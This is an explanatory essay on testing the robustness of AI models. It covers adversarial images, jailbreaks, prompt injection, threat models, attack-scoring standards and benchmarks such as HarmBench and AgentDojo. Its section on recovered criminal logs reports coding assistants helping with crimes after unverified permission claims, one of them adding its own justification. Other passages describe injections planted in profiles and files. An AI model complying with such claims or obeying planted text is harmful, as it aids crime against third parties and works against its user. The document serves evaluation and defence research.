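# Attack Testing and Expert Judgement in Evaluating the Robustness of AI Models

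## What a claim of robustness says and how it can be supported

An AI model is robust if it keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. Robustness differs from accuracy, the share of everyday inputs that a model handles correctly, because attackers do not send everyday inputs. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters that had learned to recognise spam. Since about 2013 researchers have known that much subtler changes to an input can make neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, fail. Evaluators have two main sources of evidence about a model's robustness. They can attack the model and count how often they succeed, or they can ask experts what real attackers can do and how much effort those attackers will spend.

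The subtler attacks began with images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might shift each colour value in a photograph of a cat by a few steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so that the model labels it guacamole even though a person still sees a cat.

Language models are open to other kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. The security company Lakera made a harmless game of this called Gandalf, in which players try to get a model to reveal a password it has been told to protect. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 of the players' attacks for other researchers to study.

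In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, making it act against its user's wishes. One software developer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a line to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that scanned it to write in Old English and use the address "My Lord". Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* reproduces a recruiter's message that opens "My Lord Arthur" and continues in something close to Old English. Here the recruiter was the AI's user and the developer was a third party. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes prompt injection, in which a third party acts against the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user acts against the model's designer.

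### Robust accuracy

Testing a claim of robustness requires first defining what counts as a failure and what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. They argue that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

Image classification offers the cleanest case. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to an image x, and let y be the correct label. The attacker may add a change δ to the image, so long as δ belongs to a set Δ of allowed changes. Most studies allow any change that moves no colour value by more than a small fixed amount. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, that amount is usually 8/255 of the full range. Robust accuracy (RA) is the share of the n test images for which no allowed change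 causes an error:

RA = (1/n) × (number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ)

Leaving the image alone (δ = 0) is one of the allowed changes, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts against it. So does an image for which just one change out of trillions causes an error. Robust accuracy is therefore a far stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. A standard network examined in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

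### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

For networks of practical size, nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. If each can move up to eight steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, and a single image has about 17^3,072 allowed variants, a number with 3,780 digits. No general shortcut is known. The exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, which describes a public ranking of image models by robustness. (NP-hard problems are ones for which nobody knows an efficient general method.)

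Random sampling is a poor substitute for attack testing. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of telling the two apart, but an attacker who searches for the failure may well find it.

Evaluators therefore search for errors too. An attack on an image model searches, for each image, for an allowed change that produces an error, typically by calculating which small adjustments would push the model furthest towards a wrong answer. If the search succeeds, the image is not robust, and no later result can change that. If it fails, either the image is robust or the attack missed a change that works. The images that survive therefore include every robust image and possibly some others, so their share is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

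Suppose a model labels all 1,000 images in a test set correctly. A first attack breaks 300 of them, so robust accuracy is at most 70%. A second attack on the same images breaks 250, which alone would give a weaker bound of 75%. But 100 of those 250 are images that the first attack failed to break, so the two attacks together break 400 images, and robust accuracy is at most 60%. A third attack that breaks another 80 would lower the bound to 52%, and one that breaks no new images would leave it at 60%. Further attacks can never raise the bound, because an image that one attack has broken still counts as broken if later attacks fail on it.

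Results from several attacks have to be combined image by image. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image across all the attacks before averaging. An evaluator who scored each attack separately and took the more damaging result would have reported 70%. AutoAttack, the standard test in RobustBench, applies this rule by running four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones did not break. RobustBench's ranking also records any lower figure that a further attack produces. One leading model in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, and 66.56% when its developers added another attack in their own evaluation. Such a small drop is mildly reassuring about that model's robustness, at least to similar attacks.

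Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals or attempts that succeed under stated conditions. In the worked example, the 40% success rate and the 60% upper bound on robust accuracy add up to 100% because the model labelled every unaltered image correctly. If the 1,000 images had been the correctly labelled part of a test set of 1,250, the success rate would still be 40%, but robust accuracy would be at most 600/1,250, or 48%. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses the success rate because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its ordinary error rate. Either figure is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what it is a share of.

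Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a lower bound on robust accuracy, but attacks can establish only an upper bound.

### What changes with language models

The upper-bound argument relies on a clear test of failure and a clear set of allowed changes. Image researchers could largely take both for granted, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluations of language models lack both.

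Deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, unlike checking whether an image is mislabelled, and evaluators commonly use a second language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues report that many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. Measured robustness is a reliable upper bound only if every counted success is real, because a judge that labels harmless replies as harmful can push the measurement below the true figure. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out flaws in the scoring. Gandalf avoids most of the problem because the player either has the password or does not.

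The set of allowed inputs is harder to adapt to jailbreaks. A jailbreak has no original text that it must stay close to, so researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. But a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it has obtained harmful output without revealing any new weakness. There is no standard for which inputs should count, so there is no clear equivalent of "every δ in Δ". Evaluators instead measure an attack success rate over a chosen list of goals. Half of the image argument still holds: a real success proves that a weakness exists, but repeated failures do not rule one out.

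It is also less certain how close the measured figure is to the truth for language models. Automated attacks generally broke undefended image models completely, which gave evaluators a way to check that an attack was working. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found no such check for language models. Automated attacks at the time typically had success rates well below 100% even against undefended models, and human jailbreakers still did better, so a low success rate could mean either that the model was robust or that the attack was weak.

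Researchers disagree about how much of this is a loss. Some think jailbreaks are the easier problem, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must still label real guacamole correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never output and even harder to test. Others think the vagueness is unavoidable when studying real attackers. Small changes to colour values were always a stand-in for real attacks, and a model that resists them may still fail in other ways. This view seems right, but it means evaluators must choose between a precise claim about a narrow set of attacks and a looser claim about the attacks people actually worry about. The looser claim needs more evidence than a count of failures.

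### Tests and expert estimates

Other people can repeat a test. Croce and colleagues, for example, rerun AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the figures that a model's developers submit. This works less well for commercial language models, which companies may update without notice. A test result also covers only the attacks that the evaluator ran. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Using adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to beat each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original figures could be accurate for the attacks used and still give no useful indication of what a determined attacker would achieve. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary and guide to attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,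 Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) therefore judge a defence by how it holds up against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones.

Expert estimates can cover attacks that nobody has tried. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that a specialist estimating whether a state-backed group would break into a network draws on a sense of many possible routes, including some that an explicit list of steps would leave out.

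Experts can also help estimate how much effort attackers will make, which matters because no model may be able to resist every attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. They still see value in testing, because closing off many attacks can make a model harder to break than attackers can manage or are willing to attempt. How hard is hard enough depends on the attackers, so evaluators who have measured the difficulty of breaking a model still need another source of information about the effort people will make.

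Such estimates may be wrong, and they are hard to check. The event in question may be rare or may never have happened, so there is often no record to compare them with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a partial check. A cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which the researchers had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning behind them, and objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and the estimates treated as correct were the researchers' own. An expert who notices deliberate errors may still share mistaken beliefs that are common in the field.

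In practice, attack testing also depends on expert judgement. RobustBench reports percentages to two decimal places, but expert choices affect them at every stage. Croce and colleagues chose the four attacks and adopted limits on the allowed changes that earlier researchers had set to keep the correct label the same. They also excluded some kinds of model, such as those that behave randomly, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they aren't truly robust. They acknowledge that this could bias the ranking, and they invite outsiders to submit attacks that lower a model's score. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so a less skilled team running the same kind of test could have reported much lower success rates.

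Expert estimates also rely on tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, ranked by difficulty. Experts imagine an AI model that solves tasks up to a certain level more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails on harder ones. They then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a given type of malware. Repeating the question at about five levels gives a rough curve relating test score to probability, which can be used to estimate the probability for a real model from its score. If the benchmark leaves out a skill that the crime requires, the estimate may be wrong however good the experts are, and the paper acknowledges that the overlap between tasks and crimes is often imperfect.

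The evidence needed to support a claim of robustness depends on what the developer is claiming. A test can settle the claim "Our filter blocked 99% of this published set of jailbreaks." The claim "Criminals will not get past our filter next year" also concerns attacks that nobody has written yet and the persistence of people nobody has interviewed, so a count of failed attacks alone is not enough to establish it. Most claims that bear on a decision to release a model fall somewhere between these two, and an evaluator has to ask which evidence supports each one.

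## Describing the attacker before testing

Nobody can test the claim "Criminals will not get past our filter next year" until someone specifies which criminals it covers. It could mean a teenager with a free account or a gang that employs programmers, and a filter might stop one but not the other. The threat model has to specify the attacker before testing starts, because once an attack has worked, the developer has a motive to object that no real attacker would have tried it.

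### The entries of a threat model

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe attackers by their goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They want all four to refer to the whole system that an attacker faces, of which the model is only one part. This can change whether an attack counts as a success. In one case they cite, researchers targeted the software that prepares images for a recognition model. The prepared picture showed something different from the original, and the model correctly labelled the prepared picture. The attack failed if the goal was to make the model err, but succeeded if the goal was to make the system err. Evaluators of language models face a similar choice about whether to count any forbidden sentence as a success, or only an answer complete enough to help someone commit a crime.

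An attacker's access ranges from white-box, where the attacker sees the model's internals, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its responses. Even black-box tests can overestimate what attackers can do. Several studies reported black-box attacks on image classifiers that succeeded over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, ran such attacks on commercial cloud services instead of local models and found them less effective. They attribute the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier work.

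Facebook's spam defences, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, are even harder to probe. A post has to get past four layers. The first three look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and spammer-like behaviour, and only the fourth judges the content. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Beating a copy of the content classifier therefore shows very little about whether the spam would appear on Facebook.

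The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters just as much. The developers of FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic, first tested it against attackers who did not know it existed. Those attackers failed, and the developers then tested better-informed ones. Apruzzese and colleagues think the first kind of test is worth publishing, since uninformed attackers are common. But such a test supports a claim of robustness only while attackers stay uninformed.

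Limits on queries, time and skill are easy to confuse, but an attack that uses few queries can still take a long time. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had made: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. The winning team of two finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and was the first to finish, on day 12. The fourth-placed team probably automated its queries and used little human effort.

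Suppose an evaluator had run the same contest to test the detectors. The result would have depended on the attackers' limits, even with the same detectors. With 400 queries and at least 42 days, two teams would have broken all seven detectors on all ten pages. With unlimited queries and 12 days, only the solo entrant would have. With 400 queries and 12 days, nobody would have, and the evaluator could have reported that the detectors held.

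More computing power can make an attack more successful, up to a point. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), an attack did better when it could try more candidate changes at each step, but the gains soon tailed off. An attacker can buy most of the other entries, yet researchers seldom report how much money an attack takes. In a conference presentation of their work, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) said that only three of the 88 papers they had surveyed gave a cost in dollars, and that none of the measurements covered human labour. Later work has measured the cost of attacks more directly, but an evaluator writing a threat model often still has to rely on judgement.

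### Scoring an attack with the Common Criteria

Security evaluators have been turning such judgements into numbers for years. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, comes with a method for scoring the "attack potential" that an attack requires. The evaluator adds up points for five factors. A higher total means the attack is harder, which is better for the developer. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

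A hypothetical jailbreak of a commercial chatbot takes three and a half weeks to find, using an ordinary laptop and only public information about the chatbot. The company closes suspicious accounts, so the attacker uses about thirty. The standard has no entry for accounts, but it has one for the number of product samples an attacker needs, and needing between ten and a hundred makes the window of opportunity "moderate". Two experts agree on all of this but disagree about how skilled the attacker must be.

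| Factor | Possible points | This attack | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0–19 | Two weeks to a month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0–8 | Proficient (3) or expert (6) | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0–11 | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0–9 | Standard | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 |
| Rating | | | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate |

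If the developer is seeking the standard's third level of vulnerability testing, which requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, this disagreement determines whether the product passes. It fails at 11 points and passes at 14, in which case the report lists the jailbreak as a "residual" vulnerability, meaning a known weakness that the assumed attacker could not exploit.

The definitions do not settle who is right. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Someone who has spent two years jailbreaking chatbots for fun, but does not know how their developers train them, fits part of each description. The factors also trade off against each other. If an expert could find the same jailbreak within a week, the time score would drop to 1 and the total would be 11 again.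 The evaluator therefore needs to know how long the attack would take at each level of skill, rather than assessing skill and time separately.

Sometimes part of the score can be calculated. The standard gives the example of a system whose users choose pass numbers of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567. That leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. An attacker who can make 60 guesses an hour will need about 42 hours on average. The standard scores this attack at 1 point, although its table seems to give 2, one for taking up to a week and one for "easy" access. The difference doesn't change the rating here, but a one-point error at a score of 13 would.

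The standard describes its point values as "not mathematically proven", allows intermediate values, and says that evaluators may need to adjust the table for other technologies. It also leaves motivation out of the sum, on the grounds that it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from how motivated the attackers are. The score therefore estimates how difficult an attack is, not whether anyone will attempt it.

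A more serious problem for language models is that jailbreaks can be copied. The smartcard industry faced a similar problem years ago. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, since the second becomes much easier once someone publishes a script, and then adds the two scores. For a jailbreak, the total would describe only the first user. A person who pastes in a published jailbreak needs a few minutes, no expertise, public information and a laptop, which comes to 0 or 1 points. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, calls the scaling of attacks on connected devices "catastrophic" and notes that existing scoring does not really consider attacks with several parts. An evaluator who uses this method for a chatbot should probably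 report the two scores separately and treat the lower one as the long-run figure, unless the developer can fix the vulnerability quickly.

### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ranked attackers instead of attacks in its 2024 report on theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The report defines five "operational capacity" categories by the resources behind a single operation.

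| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

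RAND's report lists 38 ways of stealing model weights. The researchers drew on interviews with security specialists to estimate how feasible each one would be for each category of attacker. These estimates are informed judgements, and the round numbers in the definitions of the attacker categories indicate orders of magnitude.

The format is useful for jailbreaks because an evaluator can hire the attacker it describes. "One capable person, several days, $1,000" is nearly a contract for a red team, the people or programs assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the red team fails, the evaluator can say fairly precisely what kind of effort the model withstood.

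The rankings themselves apply much less well to jailbreaking. A large team, infrastructure for cyberattacks and a government's legal protection help a thief break into a company, but a jailbreaker already has access to the model as a customer. Ten specialists in network intrusion may be no better at jailbreaking a chatbot than one persistent hobbyist, so an OC3 group's greater ability to steal weights does not show that it is better at jailbreaking than an OC2 individual. The comparison fails entirely at the top of the scale, because a state that has stolen the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and no longer needs jailbreaks.

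### Which attacker to assume

Security engineers have traditionally assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has ample resources, because secrets leak and a defence that depends on one may fail without warning. Attackers also adapt. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* compares a weak defence to a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. After a successful attack the defender can change the number, but the attacker can change it too, and the cipher is no more secure than before.

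There is also a logical argument for assuming a strong attacker. If attacker A can do everything attacker B can, a model that withstands A also withstands B. In the terms used earlier for images, A's set of allowed changes contains B's, so robust accuracy against A can be no higher than against B. One evaluation against a strong enough attacker would then cover all the others.

The strong attackers in research papers often cannot do everything that weak ones can. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. The standard research attacker knows everything about an image model but may shift each colour value by only a few steps. A phisher knows nothing about the model but can crop the logo in half. Each attacker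 has options the other lacks, so robustness against the first does not show whether a model is robust against the second. In their conclusion, which Boing Boing (2019) reprinted, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that small-change errors are still worth removing, but as a contribution to machine learning in general, and called for new, realistic threat models.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied how real attackers try to fool a model. Their paper is titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", where computing gradients means calculating which small changes to make, as most research attacks on images do. They examined a commercial phishing detector's records for July 2022, limited to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, and the researchers went through about 4,600 of them before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse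 it. In 25 of these the phisher had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 the logo was blurry, and in 20 the phisher had cropped something. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and the researchers found no clear sign that anyone had computed gradients to make the pages.

This is good evidence that crude methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The researchers looked only at pages the detector could not classify confidently. A page that fooled it completely would have passed with high confidence and been left out of the sample. The researchers also admit that one cannot tell from a finished page how its maker arrived at it, and they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their conference slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

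Their economic argument does not depend on that answer. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and defenders have limited budgets too. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not optimising an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the argument further for systems that watch a network for intruders. It argues that most defences against gradient attacks in this field cost a lot and return little, because outsiders can neither see such a system's gradients nor send it test queries.

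Defenders of the traditional view can reply that real attackers use crude methods because crude methods still work. Blocking those methods gives attackers a reason to try better ones. Attackers also don't need gradients to run something like a gradient attack. The study of the malware detector describes an attacker who follows almost the same procedure but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best, which takes longer. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves accept that nobody can rule out powerful attackers in the future.

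Practitioners' experience partly supports both sides. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that every threat model they examined applied somewhere in practice, but that research often gave the attacker more information than attackers usually have.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. If a model withstands a well-informed attacker with few restrictions, the result is very useful because it also applies to weaker attackers and still holds after the defence becomes public. If the model fails, the evaluator knows that a weakness exists but has to test more limited attackers to learn how many people could find it. In either case, the strong attacker must be free to use simple tricks, or the test may miss the most likely attacks.

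### What recovered logs reveal about real attackers

Until recently there was little direct evidence of how criminals get past the safeguards of language models. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, provided some. It draws on prompt logs that Talos collected from machines running AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The logs record what people asked for and, in many cases, how the model responded.

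Talos found that most of the time the user just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Other users described the work as a hacking contest or a paid search for bugs, or split a suspicious task across several sessions. One operator of a bulk-mail scheme got a model to drop its ethical objections with a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from, and the model added a justification the operator had not thought of.

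Safeguards did sometimes activate. Models often asked inexperienced bug hunters for proof of authorisation. One Brazilian Portuguese speaker was refused help with an exploit against a live website, but got help with password attacks in other conversations after briefly claiming to own the target. Another model was helping a user who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. It began to resist only after it had supplied the basic version.

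Skill still made a large difference, but mainly after attackers had got past the safeguards, which is beyond what a jailbreak evaluation measures. The novices got past the safeguards but ended up with limited tools that they could barely maintain. The most capable group built a system called Hephaestus, which divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised AI agents so that no single request looked like an attack. Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused their requests, and the operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Since getting answers from the model was seldom the obstacle in these logs, a threat model for misuse needs to describe an attacker's skill at using the answers separately from their skill at getting them.

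The logs also make the entry for access harder to fill in. A Spanish-speaking operator looking for weaknesses in Telegram apps spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then switched to an uncensored one. With its help, the operator's AI agent copied a database covering more than 1,300 users. In *The safety penalty*, also published by Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that attackers mostly do not need jailbreaks, because they can download a capable model that does not refuse them. An evaluator can still measure how hard it is to jailbreak a particular model, but a claim about what criminals will be able to do requires a threat model that includes the other models they can use.

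These cases may not generalise well. Talos describes what it found but gives no overall success rate, and it could not always tell criminals from legitimate security testers. The larger problem is that the hackers had exposed the logs online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). People who make that mistake are probably less careful than average, and perhaps less skilled.

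Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 attackers are careless and 100 are careful, and that 10% of the careless ones expose their logs but only 1% of the careful ones do. Researchers would recover logs from 90 careless attackers and one careful one. Careful attackers would make up 10% of the population but only about 1% of the evidence, and researchers could easily miss any technique that only careful attackers used. The evidence may also be biased in the other direction, because attackers who give up after the first refusal leave little for researchers to find. That would make safeguards look weaker than they are.

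So the absence of sophisticated jailbreaks from the Talos logs is poor evidence that nobody uses them. But even an unrepresentative sample can show that something happens, and in these logs people with no special skill at jailbreaking got widely used models to help with crimes by making claims that nobody checked. If evaluators start with elaborate attacks and never try a plain lie, they leave out an attacker who is known to exist.

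## Running a fixed set of attacks

Once evaluators have described the attacker, the easiest test is usually to run existing attacks. These attacks are called static because nobody redesigns them to beat a particular model. A static attack may be a list of texts to paste into a chatbot, or a search procedure that runs with the same settings on every model. A benchmark packages such attacks so that anyone can repeat the test. Its designers must specify the goals (what the attacker wants the model to do), the attacks, the budget (how many steps or tries each attack gets), the grader (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked) and the score (how the individual results become one number). If they leave any of these unspecified, two teams can test the same model and get very different scores.

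### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, the standard test for image models, addresses a problem with an older attack called projected gradient descent. The older attack changes an image in repeated steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, and brings the image back within the allowed limits whenever a step exceeds them. The evaluator has to choose the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust.

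Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a version that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps to explore widely. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the error, or if it has stopped making progress, and goes back to the best image it has found so far. AutoAttack uses this procedure in two of its four attacks:

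1. The first attack takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is low when the model is confident in the right label.
2. The second runs the same procedure with a different measure of error. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the calculated effect of any small change on the cross-entropy can round to zero, which leaves the first attack with no direction to follow. The second attack uses a ratio of gaps between the model's scores for different labels. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand would make the model look far more certain but would not change this ratio. The attack aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
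3. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It also tries nine wrong labels.
4. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that sees only the model's scores. It searches by making random changes, up to a limit of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein's results for two published defences show why one attack would not be enough. The figures are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that each model still labelled correctly.

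| Test | k-Winners-Take-All | Neural level sets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28 | 81.30 |
| First attack (cross-entropy) | 39.99 | 79.67 |
| Second attack (ratio of gaps) | 32.34 | 41.16 |
| Third attack (FAB) | 79.28 | 40.73 |
| Fourth attack (Square) | 20.44 | 47.99 |
| All four together | 18.50 | 40.22 |
| Developers' own figure | 52.4 | 43.17 |

FAB broke no images on the first model, and the cross-entropy attack broke very few on the second. An evaluator who ran only FAB on the first model, or only the cross-entropy attack on the second, could have reported a robust accuracy of about 79%. The attacks also broke different images. The first model still classified 2,044 of the 10,000 test images correctly under Square, and the other attacks broke 194 of those.

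AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an evaluation that needed far more computation. Even so, Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

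The k-Winners-Take-All model also led to a warning that AutoAttack now prints whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the other attacks achieved. Square uses less information about the model than the other three attacks, so if it does much better than they do, they have probably malfunctioned. When Croce and colleagues reran Square on this model from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

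The top model in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An influential model from 2018 scores 44.04% on the same test, so the field has made real progress on this narrow problem. The newest entries date from 2024, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

The model in second place scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. Its developers had added a component that interfered with the attacks' calculations, and an attack that allowed for this lowered its score to 73.10%. RobustBench does not flag this model's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, so the automatic warning evidently missed the problem. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators also used input changes they had developed against the older model it was based on. Recording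 the lowest known score corrects such cases only after someone has tested the model further.

Results for models that behave randomly do not belong in the CIFAR-10 table, because these models need a different version of AutoAttack, which averages its calculations over repeated runs. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported 76.63% for such a model in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. That is higher than any figure in the table, but they treat the table only as context because the two tests differ.

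### HarmBench: a benchmark for jailbreaks

Jailbreak researchers had no common test of this kind in early 2024. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found at least nine different ways of evaluating automated attacks in earlier papers. The length of the replies also varied between papers, and this alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench has 510 goals, called behaviours, of which 400 use only text and 110 include an image. The researchers wrote them after studying the usage policies of four AI companies, and tried to leave out requests that many people would make for good reasons. They also wanted goals for which a model would provide help beyond what a web search offers. In a small check, one researcher found answers on Google for about half of the requests sampled from two older collections, but for none of the 20 sampled HarmBench requests that came with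 detailed background information.

An attack first turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. With randomness switched off, the model then replies with up to 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A second language model grades the reply, except in tests for copyrighted text, which a separate program checks. Mazeika and colleagues trained the grading model themselves and published it, partly because a company can change a commercial model without notice, which would make scores from before and after the change impossible to compare.

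Under HarmBench's rules, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker asked, even if it does so badly. A model that writes malware full of errors has failed the test. This rule tests a model's safeguards separately from its skill, so an incompetent model does not look safe. But the score is a poor measure of how much help a criminal would get.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, which contradicted earlier findings.

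### AgentDojo: a benchmark for prompt injection

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, test AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while an attacker has planted text in the file telling the agent to send money somewhere else. The first version had four simulated settings, and the researchers paired every user task with every attacker task in the same setting:

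| Setting | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The grader is ordinary code that checks the simulated world afterwards, for instance whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the grader too.

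They report three scores: how often the agent completes the user's task when nobody is attacking, how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. An agent that does nothing would do well on the third score alone. In the first tests, even the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents less than 25% of the time. Adding a detector for injections cut the attacks' success rate to 8%. But detectors can also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. In a later test in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed about 61% of users' tasks under attack with no defence, and only 32% with a detector.

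More capable models were generally easier to attack in the original tests, probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it. AgentDojo therefore lets evaluators give the agent that task as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for what the attack could achieve. If the agent fails at the task even then, its failure to complete it under attack is only weak evidence that it can resist injections.

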